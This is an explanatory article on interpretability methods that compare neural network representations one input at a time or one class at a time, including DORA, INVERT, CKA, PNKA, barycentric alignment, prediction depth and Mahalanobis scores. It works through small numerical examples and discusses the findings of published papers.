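# Point-wise and class-wise analysis of neural network representations

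## What do point-wise and class-wise analysis mean?

Point-wise and class-wise analysis are two interpretability methods for studying the internal activity of a trained neural network. A point-wise analysis produces a result for each input, such as a single photograph. A class-wise analysis pools all the inputs that share a label, such as all photographs labelled "cat", and produces one result for them together. The two can lead to different conclusions about the same network, because a class can look well ordered as a whole even when the representations of some of its inputs lie among those of another class.

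### Rows, columns and labels

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and computes a new list for the next layer. In an image classifier, the first list holds the pixel values and the last holds one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The numbers in the lists between these two are called activations. A unit is one coordinate of a layer, either a neuron or, in a convolutional network (which slides small filters across the image), a channel. A channel produces a grid of activations, one for each position in the image, which researchers often average into a single number. An input's representation at a layer is the vector of activations the network produces there for that input.

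Suppose that a small classifier sorts photographs into cats and dogs, and that one of its layers has three units. Six photographs might give this table (the numbers are invented):

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | cat |
| Image 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | cat |
| Image 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 | cat |
| Image 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 | dog |
| Image 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 | dog |
| Image 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 | dog |

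The three numbers in each row are one image's representation. Each column holds one unit's activations over all the images. The label beside each row came with the dataset; the network did not compute it. A class is the set of inputs with the same label, whatever the network predicts for them. If the network classified image 3 as a dog, image 3 would still count as a cat in a class-wise analysis.

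Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, write the same table as a matrix $R$ with $N$ rows, one per input, and $D$ columns, one per unit. Row $i$ is what the first $l$ layers make of input $X_i$:

$$R_i = (f^{(l)} \circ \cdots \circ f^{(1)})(X_i)$$

They call the whole matrix a "representation" and each row an "instance representation". Other researchers use "representation" for a row, and a few use it for a column.

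Image 3, a cat, is closer to all three dogs than to either of the other cats. Its straight-line distance to image 5, a dog, is 1, while its distance to the nearest cat, image 1, is 6. This is a point-wise result because it concerns a single image, and each of the other five images would have its own result.

For a class-wise result, we average the rows of each class. The class mean is (3, 2, 1) for the cats and (1, 4, 1) for the dogs. The average squared distance of an image from its class mean is 10 for the cats and 2 for the dogs, so the cats vary much more around their mean. But image 3 alone accounts for 19 of the 30 units of squared distance among the cats. From the class figures alone, we could not tell whether the layer scatters cats in general or has misplaced one of them. We also could not learn how the layer usually represents cats from the distances for image 3 alone.

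The two analyses also produce different numbers of scores. The test set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 10,000 images, so a point-wise analysis yields 10,000 scores and a class-wise analysis yields ten.

### Early tools with both views

*Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018), a survey of visualisation software, treats "instance-level observation", in which a developer follows one familiar input through the network, separately from the analysis of groups of inputs. According to the survey, group-level analysis may lose some detail but lets developers check average performance over different groups. One system in the survey, ActiVis, which engineers at Facebook used, let people compare single inputs and groups of their own choosing on one screen.

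*NeuralDivergence* (Park, Hohman and Chau, 2019) presents a tool that comes even closer to contrasting an input with a class. For each unit, it draws a bar showing the distribution of a whole class's activations and marks a single image's activation as a dot, so the image can be described relative to the class. In their example, a one-pixel attack changes one pixel of a cat picture so that the network, a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10 with 93% test accuracy, classifies it as a dog. In the last two layers, though, the dots for the altered cat often fall outside the region where most dogs lie, while the dots for an unaltered cat fall where most cats lie. Park and colleagues suggest that this gap might help detect attacks. The evidence is thin because it comes from an illustrative scenario with an imaginary analyst and a pair of pictures, and they did not count how often attacked images behave this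 way.

### Where the contrast was drawn in these words

The terms "point-wise" and "class-wise" come from a master's thesis at AGH University in Kraków, *Characterization of topological structures in different neural network architectures* (Świder, 2024). Świder calls two existing methods, DORA and INVERT, point-wise because they take "a representation of a single input" as their point of analysis. The thesis contrasts them with the class-wise work of Jamroż and Kurdziel (2022), who estimated a probability distribution over the representations of each class in *Neural Representations Reveal Distinct Modes of Class Fitting in Residual Convolutional Networks*. (Kurdziel supervised the thesis.) Świder also analyzes each class separately, and proposes "global analysis", which would not divide the representations by class, as a next step.

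The class-wise half of this classification is right. The point-wise half does not survive a reading of the DORA and INVERT papers.

Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, define a "neural representation" as a function that takes any input and returns one real number, and a layer as a set of such functions. A representation in this sense is a unit, so it corresponds to a column of the table. DORA looks for units that differ from the rest of their layer. For each unit it starts from random noise and adjusts an image step by step to drive that unit's activation as high as it can. It then feeds the finished images to the network and records the average activation of every unit in the layer. Unit $i$ thereby gets a vector of averages $r_i$, and the distance between two units depends on the angle between their vectors:

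$$d(i,j) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1 - \cos(r_i, r_j)}$$

If two units respond to the same things, each will also respond to the images made for the other, and the distance between them will be small. An outlier is a unit far from its neighbours by this measure. Since the method makes its own images, it can run without a dataset, in which case it has no "single input from the data set" to analyse.

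DORA's findings are also about units. In ResNet18, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, DORA flagged a handful of the 512 units in the layer before the output. The images made for one of them, unit 154, contained patterns like Chinese characters. To check this, Bykov and colleagues added random Chinese watermarks to photographs and measured how well the unit's activation distinguished them from clean ones. The AUC was 0.94, which means that a randomly chosen watermarked picture activates the unit more strongly than a randomly chosen clean one 94% of the time. ImageNet has no class for watermarks, so the network probably learned to respond to them by accident from its training pictures. Such responses can persist after retraining. In another network, DenseNet121, a unit that responded to Latin text had an AUC of 0.84 before further training on chest X-rays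 and 0.81 afterward.

INVERT keeps the same definition of a representation and asks which human concept a unit picks out best. For a unit $f$ and a concept $c$, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, take every pair made of one input $x$ without the concept and one input $y$ with it, and compute the share of pairs that the unit ranks correctly:

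$$d(f,c) = \frac{\#\{(x,y) : f(x) < f(y)\}}{\#\{(x,y)\}}$$

INVERT's score is again the AUC. The table of cats and dogs has nine pairs of a cat and a dog. Unit 1 has a higher activation for the cat in six of them, so its score for the concept "cat" is 6/9, or about 0.67, where 0.5 would be chance. INVERT labels the unit with the highest-scoring concept, which can combine several concepts with AND, OR and NOT. *CoSy* (2024), a study of how to evaluate such labels, also describes INVERT as searching for the concept that maximises a neuron's AUC.

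On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, the best single label for unit 154 of ResNet18 was "African chameleon". After the researchers added 50 pictures with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones, the best label became "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99, even though the unit had not changed. The first label was only the best of those available, and any method that names units from a fixed set of labels can produce a misleading name when a better label is missing.

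INVERT is the harder of the two to place, because it pools inputs by label, as a class-wise analysis does. When the aim is to name a unit, the result describes the unit. But the same scores can also be used to find the best unit for a given class. In a later experiment in the INVERT paper, the researchers used a different network and looked up the best unit for each of 1,473 concepts, including unit 61 for "boat", unit 899 for "house" and unit 575 for "lakeside". These results describe classes, so that experiment is entirely class-wise.

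Świder was most likely misled by the word "representation", whose meaning varies even within one research group. Jamroż, Kurdziel and Opala used it in 2020 for a filter's responses over a fixed sequence of inputs, but Jamroż and Kurdziel later used it for an input's vector, as they point out. The thesis can be read more charitably in two ways, though neither matches the reason Świder gives. DORA's maps of a layer draw every unit as a dot, so the method does analyse points of a kind. Its designers also suggest using the units they find to pick out contaminated images, and a watermark score for each image would be a point-wise result.

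*Pointwise Representational Similarity* (Kolling, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) uses PNKA, a method that is point-wise in the proper sense because it scores how similarly two networks represent each individual input.

### What the two terms leave open

"Point-wise" and "class-wise" specify what a result describes. A result can also describe a unit, as with DORA, or a whole dataset, as with most of the measures that Klabunde and colleagues survey, which reduce two tables to one number. A researcher must also make two other choices, and disagreements that seem to be about point-wise versus class-wise analysis may come from one of these.

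Class-wise analyses can differ in how they summarize a class. They might use its mean, its spread around the mean, its density (an estimate of how probable each region of the space is for members of the class) or its shape, such as whether its points form one clump or several. Two classes can have the same mean and spread even if one is a single clump and the other is two clumps with a gap between them. Comparing the means of these classes would show no difference, but comparing their shapes would.

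The other choice is the reference set, which is the set of inputs that one input's representation is compared with. The same image at the same layer can be an outlier in one reference set and not in another. Image 3 is an outlier among the cats, its own class, where it lies 4.4 from the mean, but not among the dogs, where it lies 1.7 from the mean.

As that example shows, a point-wise analysis can use labels and class averages. It is still point-wise because the final score is for one image. A class-wise analysis can likewise use scores for single inputs. For example, Jamroż and Kurdziel compute how probable each image is under the distribution for its class, then average these point-wise values within each class.

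| Work | What the result is about | Summary | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolling and colleagues (PNKA) | an input | its similarities to all the inputs | its similarities in a second network |
| Jamroż and Kurdziel | a class | density | a plain bell-shaped distribution; other classes |
| Świder | a class | shape | other classes, layers and networks |
| Bykov and colleagues (DORA) | a unit | average activations on images made for it | other units of the layer |
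| Bykov and colleagues (INVERT) | a unit | ranking of its activations | inputs with and without a concept |

### Local and global explanations

Explainable AI, the field from which DORA and INVERT come, has a similar, older distinction between local and global explanations. A local explanation accounts for a network's output on one input, often with a heat map of the pixels that mattered most. A global explanation describes the network's general strategy across a dataset, or the role of one of its components. However, point-wise analysis is not equivalent to local explanation, nor class-wise analysis to global explanation.

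Local explanations are about outputs. Image 3's position among the dogs at one layer describes its representation but doesn't determine the output, because later layers may still move the image back to the cats. Its position also doesn't show which pixels put it there. Global explanations include accounts of single units, which need not mention any class. DORA and INVERT are both global methods by their designers' description, which is one more reason not to call them point-wise. Kolling and colleagues use "local" for the representation of one input and "global" for a set of inputs, and neither use involves explaining outputs.

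An example from the INVERT paper has a global and a local part but is neither point-wise nor class-wise. ResNet18's score for the class "carton" depends heavily on two units, which INVERT labels "box" (unit 296) and "Chinese text" (unit 154). These labels are global because they apply to the units whatever the input. The local part is an analysis of one photograph of a carton with a watermark. Bykov and colleagues split the heat map for the photograph's "carton" score into a separate map for each unit. The map for unit 296 highlights the box, and the map for unit 154 highlights only the watermark. This explains one output in terms of two units, but it does not compare the photograph's representation with that of any other input or give a result for cartons as a class.

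## How can the representation of one input be compared across networks?

Two networks of the same design, trained on the same photographs from different random starting weights, will produce different vectors at the same layer for the same picture of a cat. The angle between these vectors doesn't show whether the networks represent the cat alike, because training does not match unit 1 of the first network to unit 1 of the second, so the vectors use unrelated coordinates. For networks whose layers have different numbers of units, the angle is not even defined.

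Rotating a network's activation space means multiplying every representation by the same orthogonal matrix $Q$, one with $QQ^\top = I$. (Reflections and reorderings of the units are also orthogonal matrices.) This changes the vectors but preserves the distances and angles between them. The network's output can also stay the same. If the next layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$, replacing $W$ with $Q^\top W$ cancels the rotation. Two networks that compute exactly the same function could therefore represent our cat with vectors at right angles to each other.

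Kolling and colleagues tested direct comparison on pairs of real image classifiers. For each image, they measured the cosine of the angle between the two networks' vectors (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) and the share of the image's nearest neighbours that the networks had in common. The two measures were not positively correlated.

We can compare an input's representation with those of other inputs in one network, then check whether the second network arranges them in the same way. We can also find the rotation that best aligns one network's representations with the other's, apply it, and compare the input's two vectors directly.

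### CKA: one score for a whole set of inputs

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two representations arrange a whole set of inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) brought it into wide use for neural networks. The formula is older, and the paper's slides also list it as the RV-coefficient (1976) and Tucker's congruence coefficient (1951).

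Let $Y$ be the table of representations from the first network and $Z$ the table from the second, with the same $N$ inputs in the same order. The numbers of columns may differ. First subtract from each column its mean, so that both sets of points are centred on zero. Then compute the inner product of every pair of rows within each table:

$$K(Y) = YY^\top, \qquad K(Z) = ZZ^\top$$

Each of these matrices has $N$ rows and $N$ columns, whatever the width of the layer. Entry $(i,j)$ is large when inputs $i$ and $j$ lie far from the centre in the same direction, and negative when they lie on opposite sides. CKA is the cosine between the two matrices, read as two long lists of numbers:

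$$\text{CKA}(Y,Z) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K(Y)_{ij}\,K(Z)_{ij}}{\lVert K(Y)\rVert \, \lVert K(Z)\rVert}$$

Here $\lVert K \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $K$. A score of 1 means the two arrangements match, up to a rotation and a change of overall size.

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a sanity check for any such measure. Given two networks that differ only in their random starting weights, the measure should rate a layer of one as most similar to the same layer of the other. Studies of such pairs have reported CKA above 0.9 at the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. However, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt pointed out in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) that widely used measures often give conflicting results about whether these networks have learned similar representations. CKA has stayed popular, but *Kernel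 Alignment Using Manifold Approximation* (2025) proposes a replacement on the grounds that CKA does not account for the curved surface on which the representations may lie.

A CKA of 0.9 between two networks could mean that every input's representation differs a little, or that most match closely and a few differ a lot.

### PNKA: one score for each input

Pointwise normalized kernel alignment, or PNKA, uses the same two matrices but compares them one row at a time. Row $i$ of $K(Y)$ lists the inner products of input $i$ with all the inputs, itself included, in the first network. Row $i$ of $K(Z)$ does the same for the second. PNKA is the cosine between these two rows:

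$$\text{PNKA}(Y,Z,i) = \frac{K(Y)_i \cdot K(Z)_i}{\lVert K(Y)_i\rVert \, \lVert K(Z)_i\rVert}$$

Rotating the activations does not change the score, because the rotated table $YQ$ has the same matrix, $YQQ^\top Y^\top = YY^\top$. Multiplying all the activations by a constant $\alpha$ does not change it either, because this multiplies every entry of $K(Y)$ by $\alpha^2$, and a cosine does not depend on the length of its vectors.

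A small example shows the score at work. Suppose that a layer with two units places four inputs at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their mean is already zero. The matrix of inner products is

$$K(Y) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the second network's representations are those of the first rotated by 90 degrees. Input 1 is now at (0, 1), and all four inputs are at right angles to their original positions, so the direct cosine is 0 for every input. The rotation leaves the matrix $K$ unchanged, so PNKA is 1 for every input.

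Now let inputs 1 and 3 swap places instead, while inputs 2 and 4 stay where they are. The new matrix is

$$K(Z) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 & 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

For input 1, the rows (1, −1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, −1) have an inner product of 1, and each has length $\sqrt{2}$, so PNKA is 0.5. The other three inputs also score 0.5. Inputs 2 and 4 did not move, but they score as low as inputs 1 and 3, which did, because each now has a different input opposite it across the centre. For example, input 2 was opposite input 1 and is now opposite input 3.

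The question of which inputs moved has no answer here, so this is not a defect of PNKA. Swapping inputs 2 and 4 instead would have produced exactly the same matrix $K(Z)$. The two outcomes are mirror images, so no measure that ignores rotations and reflections can tell them apart. A low PNKA score is evidence that an input's relations to the other inputs have changed, which is a weaker claim than that the input itself has moved.

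PNKA responds to some changes that the next layer's weights could undo as easily as a rotation. For example, stretching the second network's space threefold along the diagonal through (1, 1) lowers all four scores to 0.78.

| Change in the second network | Direct cosine, inputs 1 to 4 | PNKA, inputs 1 to 4 | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn by 90 degrees | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Inputs 1 and 3 swap | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
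| Threefold stretch along the diagonal | 0.89, 0.89, 0.89, 0.89 | 0.78, 0.78, 0.78, 0.78 | 0.78 |

CKA equals the average PNKA in each of these cases, but only because the four inputs lie equally far from the centre. In general CKA is a weighted sum of the PNKA scores, where the weight of input $i$ is

$$w_i = \frac{\lVert K(Y)_i\rVert \, \lVert K(Z)_i\rVert}{\lVert K(Y)\rVert \, \lVert K(Z)\rVert}$$

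CKA gives more weight to inputs far from the mean because their rows have larger norms, while a plain average of PNKA scores weights every input equally.

### What PNKA finds in image classifiers

Kolling and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights. They computed PNKA for the 10,000 test images at the penultimate layer and averaged their results over three pairs. CKA and mean PNKA were both 0.925. Most images had high scores, meaning that the two networks represented them similarly, but about 710 images, or 7%, scored below 0.85.

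The cutoff of 0.85 has no special standing. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the average image falls below it:

| Dataset | Network | Test accuracy | CKA | Mean PNKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 95% | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 93% | 0.895 | 0.893 |
| CIFAR-10 | Inception-v3 | 95% | 0.916 | 0.915 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 77% | 0.741 | 0.733 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 73% | 0.658 | 0.668 |
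| CIFAR-100 | Inception-v3 | 79% | 0.798 | 0.792 |

Kolling and colleagues tested the PNKA score by finding each image's nearest neighbours in both networks and counting how many were the same. Images with higher PNKA had more neighbours in common across the two networks. This held for all three architectures, both datasets, and neighbourhoods of up to a fifth of the test set.

They also compared the scores with the networks' predictions. They counted an image as a case of agreement only if all six networks (two in each of three pairs) predicted the same class, and as correct only if all six were right. The networks disagreed on most of the images with low PNKA, and most of those were also misclassified. The second finding follows in part from the first, since two networks that predict different classes can't both be right. A trained classifier also tends to cluster each class tightly around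 its mean in the penultimate layer, so PNKA there may largely reflect whether the two networks put the image in the same class. For classifiers, comparing the predictions directly would be a quicker way to find the images on which they disagree. PNKA is more useful at layers, or in models, that have no predictions to compare.

Kolling and colleagues also tested inputs unlike the training data, usually called out-of-distribution inputs. They altered 10% of the test images, blurring some, warping some with an elastic distortion, and attacking others with small adversarial changes that drove a network's accuracy to about zero. The altered images scored lower than the unaltered ones in every case. The results for blurring and warping are more informative, because they designed the adversarial changes against one network of each pair, so a mismatch with the other network is unsurprising. None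 of these tests used photographs of unfamiliar things, which are perhaps the out-of-distribution inputs that a deployed classifier is most likely to receive.

### Removing units and debiasing words

The two tables in PNKA can come from two separately trained networks or from one network before and after a change. In the second case, the lowest scores point to the inputs that the change affected most.

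Kolling and colleagues used PNKA, a point-wise score computed without labels, to study single units. They removed the 512 units in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18 one at a time, computed PNKA between the full layer and each reduced layer, and took the 100 images with the lowest scores. For 278 of the 512 units, more than half of those 100 images belonged to one class.

They then picked the 50 units most strongly tied to each class and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on those units' activations alone. The probe classified 98% of cats correctly with the 50 "cat" units, 82% with 50 random units, and none with the 50 units least tied to cats.

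These figures overstate how specialised the units are. A probe that labels too many images "cat" will also classify nearly all the cats correctly. Overall accuracy fell from 93% with random units to 83% with the "cat" units, and to 61% with the "horse" units. The probe on the "horse" units classified more than 99% of horses correctly, but only about 1% of deer and under 1% of frogs. The results were similar when Kolling and colleagues chose the units by how strongly they activated, an older and simpler method.

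PNKA was more useful on word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word. Researchers had developed several ways to remove gender stereotypes from GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings. The standard test for these methods, SemBias, uses sets of four word pairs. In each set, one pair differs in gender by definition ("waiter" and "waitress"), one reflects a gender stereotype ("doctor" and "nurse"), and two are unrelated to gender (such as "dog" and "cat"). The test subtracts one vector from the other in each pair and finds the pair whose difference is closest to the direction from "she" to "he". In a debiased embedding, that should be the pair that differs in gender by definition.

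The original GloVe picked that pair 80.2% of the time and the stereotype pair 10.9% of the time. GN-GloVe, a debiased version, picked them 97.7% and 1.4% of the time. Kolling and colleagues compared the two sets of embeddings with PNKA and found that the words that had changed most were those with gender in their definition. Debiasing was supposed to leave these words alone and change words like "doctor" and "nurse". They then measured how far each word's vector extends along the line between "she" and "he". GN-GloVe scored better because it had mostly strengthened the gender component of words like "waitress", which made the right pair easier to pick out. It had done little to weaken that component in the stereotyped words.

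PNKA alone could not have settled this, because a low score measures the size of a change but not its direction. It did identify the words that needed a closer look, which the overall test results had not.

The CIFAR-10 results above come from *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, which Kolling and colleagues posted in May 2023. In May 2025 they replaced it with a revision called *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity*, so readers who look for these experiments may find the revision instead. They published the revision in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and its abstract presents PNKA as a tool for auditing fairness and does not mention image classifiers.

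The revised paper adds a finding on tabular data about people. Group fairness methods, which aim to treat protected groups equally on average, changed the representations of a small part of the population and left most people's nearly unchanged. Individual fairness methods, which aim to treat similar people similarly, changed almost everyone's. An average over the population would have hidden this difference. The revised paper also reports that PNKA scores reliably predict how models trained on the altered representations will behave.

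### Barycentric alignment: undoing the rotation first

In *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, Saha, He and Khosla (2026) rotate the representations of many networks into one shared space and then compare an input's vectors directly.

The method starts with a table of representations $X_i$ from each network, all for the same training inputs. If some networks have fewer units than others, zeros fill the missing columns. The average of all the tables serves as the first template, $M$. For each network, the method then finds the rotation or reflection that brings its table as close as possible to the template:

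$$T_i = \arg\min_{R} \lVert X_i R - M \rVert \quad \text{where } R \text{ is orthogonal}$$

This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. If the singular value decomposition of $X_i^\top M$ is $U\Sigma V^\top$, the best $R$ is $UV^\top$. The method averages the rotated tables to get a new template, aligns every network to it, and repeats until the template barely changes. The final template is the barycentre, or average arrangement, of the networks. The procedure is only guaranteed to reach a local optimum, so a better alignment may exist.

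To score a new input $j$, the method applies the stored rotations to its vectors and averages the cosine over all pairs of networks. With $n$ networks, and with $y'_{pj}$ for the rotated vector from network $p$, the score is

$$S_j = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{p \neq q} \cos(y'_{pj},\, y'_{qj})$$

Saha and colleagues call this the consistency score. For image classifiers, they learned the rotations from 45,000 of ImageNet's validation images and used the other 5,000 for scoring.

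They first tested whether the alignment works. For each of the 5,000 images, they took its vector from one network and looked for the nearest vector in another. Among 21 classifiers trained with labels, from AlexNet (2012) to recent transformers, the nearest vector belonged to the same image between 64% and 87% of the time, depending on the network. Chance would be 0.02%. In a pool of only ResNets, it was about 99%. For a pool of language models, tested on 300 held-out six-word sentences, it ranged from 55% to 97%.

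These figures make the alignment look closer than it is, because an image's vector can be closer to its counterpart than to 4,999 others without being very close to it. Across images, the matched coordinates of two networks in the 21-network pool had an average correlation of only 0.35 to 0.53.

The method also works when the networks take different kinds of input. Saha and colleagues aligned vision models with language models using 800 photographs paired with captions, then tested 200 new pairs. In the shared space, the right photograph ranked first for 54% of captions, compared with 52.5% for CLIP, a model trained from the start on pairs of images and captions. When matching photographs to captions, the shared space scored 41.5% and CLIP scored 58%.

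### What makes networks agree on an image?

The images with the highest consistency scores show one clear, typical object, while those with the lowest tend to be cluttered, ambiguous or odd. Saha and colleagues found a strong correlation between an image's score and its prototypicality, or how close it lies to the mean of its category. The consistency score therefore carries some information about an image's place in its class, even though it uses no labels. Both quantities come from features of trained networks, so the correlation is not independent evidence that high-scoring images are easy in any wider sense.

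The score also rose with the number of networks that gave an image the same label, right or wrong. This result, from a different method, larger photographs and many more networks, matches Kolling and colleagues' finding about disagreement. In language, high-scoring sentences were plain descriptions of everyday scenes, while low-scoring ones included scientific statements and scraps of web text. The best single predictor of a sentence's score was the probability that GPT-2 XL, an older language model, assigned to it. That relation was weak, with a partial correlation of 0.19 after controlling for the sentence's other measured properties.

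Saha and colleagues tested whether ambiguous images are also hard for people and found little evidence that they are. They compared the scores with human data from THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, and found no significant relation to how well people remember an image, how consistently they name the object in it, or how easily they recognise it. Scores computed from brain scans of four people looking at photographs also had little correlation with scores from ResNets. Saha and colleagues conclude that the score tracks difficulty for networks more than it tracks human perception.

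The THINGS result is weak support for that conclusion, though the conclusion may still be right. The rotations were learned from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, so the images used for the alignment probably had no category for many of the objects in THINGS. In a separate check, Saha and colleagues learned the rotations without one category, and the scores for images in that category were then largely uncorrelated with their usual values. If the scores for many THINGS images were unreliable in the same way, they could have hidden a real relation to human judgments.

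### Does alignment remove the dependence on other inputs?

Saha and colleagues object that PNKA's score for an image depends on which other images are in the evaluation set, and that PNKA compares only two networks at a time.

The four-input example supports the first objection. After inputs 1 and 3 swap places, every input scores 0.5. Leaving input 3 out of the evaluation, centring the remaining three and recomputing PNKA raises the score of input 1 to 0.79 and the scores of inputs 2 and 4 to 0.94. The scores rise even though neither the networks nor their vectors for these three inputs have changed.

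They describe their own score, by contrast, as "independent of the surrounding stimulus set". This is true of the test images, since adding or removing some doesn't change the score of any other image once the rotations are fixed. But the rotations come from a training set, and the check with the left-out category shows how much the score can depend on it. When they kept the category and removed all the others, the scores barely changed. The important thing therefore seems to be whether the training set contains inputs of the same kind as the one being scored.

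The swapped inputs also show how the training set can determine which inputs appear to have moved. If we align the second network with the first on those four inputs, there are two equally good solutions. One leaves the second network as it is, so that inputs 1 and 3 score 0 and inputs 2 and 4 score 1. The other reflects it, which reverses the scores. If we add a fifth input that lies at (2, 0) in both networks, the only best solution is to leave the second network as it is, and inputs 1 and 3 count as having moved. If the fifth input instead lies at (2, 0) in the first network and at (0, 2) in the second, the only best solution is the reflection, and inputs 2 and 4 count as having moved. An exact tie is very unlikely with tens of thousands of varied training images, but whether an input has moved still depends on which inputs were used to fit the alignment.

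PNKA could gain most of the same stability with a small change. We could choose a reference set once, centre on its mean, and compare each new image with that set instead of with the rest of the evaluation set. Adding images would then not change existing scores. The scores would still depend on the choice of reference set, much as Saha and colleagues' scores depend on the choice of training set.

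The objection that PNKA compares only pairs of networks is partly about convenience, since we can average it over all pairs in a population (210 pairs for 21 networks). Alignment is simpler because each network needs only one rotation. Either way, the result depends on which networks are in the pool, though this seems to matter little for image classifiers. Scores from convolutional networks correlated highly with scores from transformers, as did scores from small networks with those from large ones. For language models, the correlations between different kinds of pool were only moderate. Pools of untrained image networks gave scores largely unrelated to those from trained ones, which suggests that the agreement comes from training and not from the images or the architecture alone.

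Averaging over a small pool also lets one network that differs from the others pull down the score of an image on which the rest agree. In a pool of three, that network is part of two of the three pairs. Some of the mixed pools that Saha and colleagues used were about this small. A low average there does not show which network disagrees, but separate scores for each pair would.

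## What does one input's representation show within a single network?

PNKA and the consistency score both need at least two networks. With only one, we can compare an input's representation with those of other inputs in the same network, either by finding its nearest neighbours at each layer or by measuring its distance from each class. We can also train new networks without the input and check whether they still predict its label.

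### Nearest neighbours at each layer

The layers of a trained classifier gradually bring inputs of the same class together. Some inputs join a class in the early layers and others only near the output. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measure this with a score called prediction depth:

1. Record the representations of all the training images at several layers, counting the raw pixels as layer 0 and the final class probabilities as the last layer.
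2. At each of these layers, find the 30 training images nearest to the input and take the most common label among them.
3. Compare these votes with the network's own prediction. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which every vote, through to the last layer, matches that prediction.

Suppose a network classifies a photograph as a cat, and the neighbours' votes from layer 0 to layer 5 are dog, cat, dog, cat, cat, cat. The prediction depth is 3. The match at layer 1 does not count because the vote changes back to dog at layer 2.

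The votes have to match the network's prediction, not the label, so a wrong prediction can have a low depth. Baldock and colleagues also considered using a linear classifier at each layer instead of the neighbours. But in a VGG16, a linear classifier could separate all the CIFAR-10 training images after the first convolution, so nearly all of them would have looked easy.

They trained 250 networks for each combination of three architectures (ResNet18, VGG16 and a plain fully connected network) and four datasets. Average depth in the ResNets was lowest for Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing), followed by SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is roughly how a person would rank the tasks from easiest to hardest. Images with a depth of 0 were typical members of their class, while those that settled only at the last layer were mislabelled or confusing.

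Networks also learned images with low prediction depth earlier in training and classified them correctly more often. An image's prediction depth in one ResNet18 predicted how much 24 other ResNet18s agreed on its class. Prediction depth is therefore a sign of uncertainty that takes little compute, since it needs only one network.

These networks were small, and the ResNets reached only 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Baldock and colleagues expected the results to hold for larger models and other tasks but did not test this. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses prediction depth in a visual tool, alongside a measure of disagreement among human annotators, but does not evaluate the score itself. It may be better to average prediction depth over several networks, because *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (2024), a comparison of difficulty scores,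 found that they varied a lot between single training runs, although 85% of the variation among examples lay along one direction common to all the scores.

### The same image in and out of training

Each of the 250 networks trained on a random 90% of the images, so every image had one average depth when it was in the training set and another when it was not. The two can differ widely. Baldock and colleagues describe four extremes, shown here with the birds of CIFAR-10:

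| Depth when left out | Depth when in training | Description | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Easy | Small garden birds |
| Low | High | Looks like a different class | Birds in flight against a blue sky, which look like airplanes |
| High | Low | Ambiguous unless the label is given | Ostriches |
| High | High | Ambiguous | Unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird |

Baldock and colleagues trained VGG16s on CIFAR-10 with random labels on 40% of the images to see how a network processes mislabelled images. In the earlier layers, a mislabelled image's neighbours tended to come from its original class. The image moved towards others with its new label only in the later layers.

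They also took the 100 images closest to the "ambiguous unless the label is given" extreme and used the neighbours' vote at layer 4 as the prediction, which raised accuracy on these images from 25% to 98%. This doesn't give us a way to improve predictions on new images, because finding the 100 images required their depths in training, and therefore their labels. The selection also favours images that a middle layer gets right, because a low depth in training suggests that the middle layers place an image among its own class, and a high depth outside training means that the vote changed late.

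### Distance from each class

The neighbours' vote always names a class, even for an input unlike anything in the training set. To detect such inputs, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far an input lies from every class. They model the representations of each class $c$ as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud with its own mean $\mu_c$. All the clouds share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how representations vary around their class means. For an input $x$ with representation $f(x)$, the Mahalanobis score is

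$$M(x) = \max_c \; -(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

This is minus the squared distance to the nearest class mean, so the highest possible score is 0. The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes a given distance count for less in directions where the classes vary widely. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated units, the first with a variance of 4 and the second with a variance of 0.25. An input 2 away from its nearest class mean along the first unit scores −4/4 = −1, while an input 2 away along the second scores −4/0.25 = −16.

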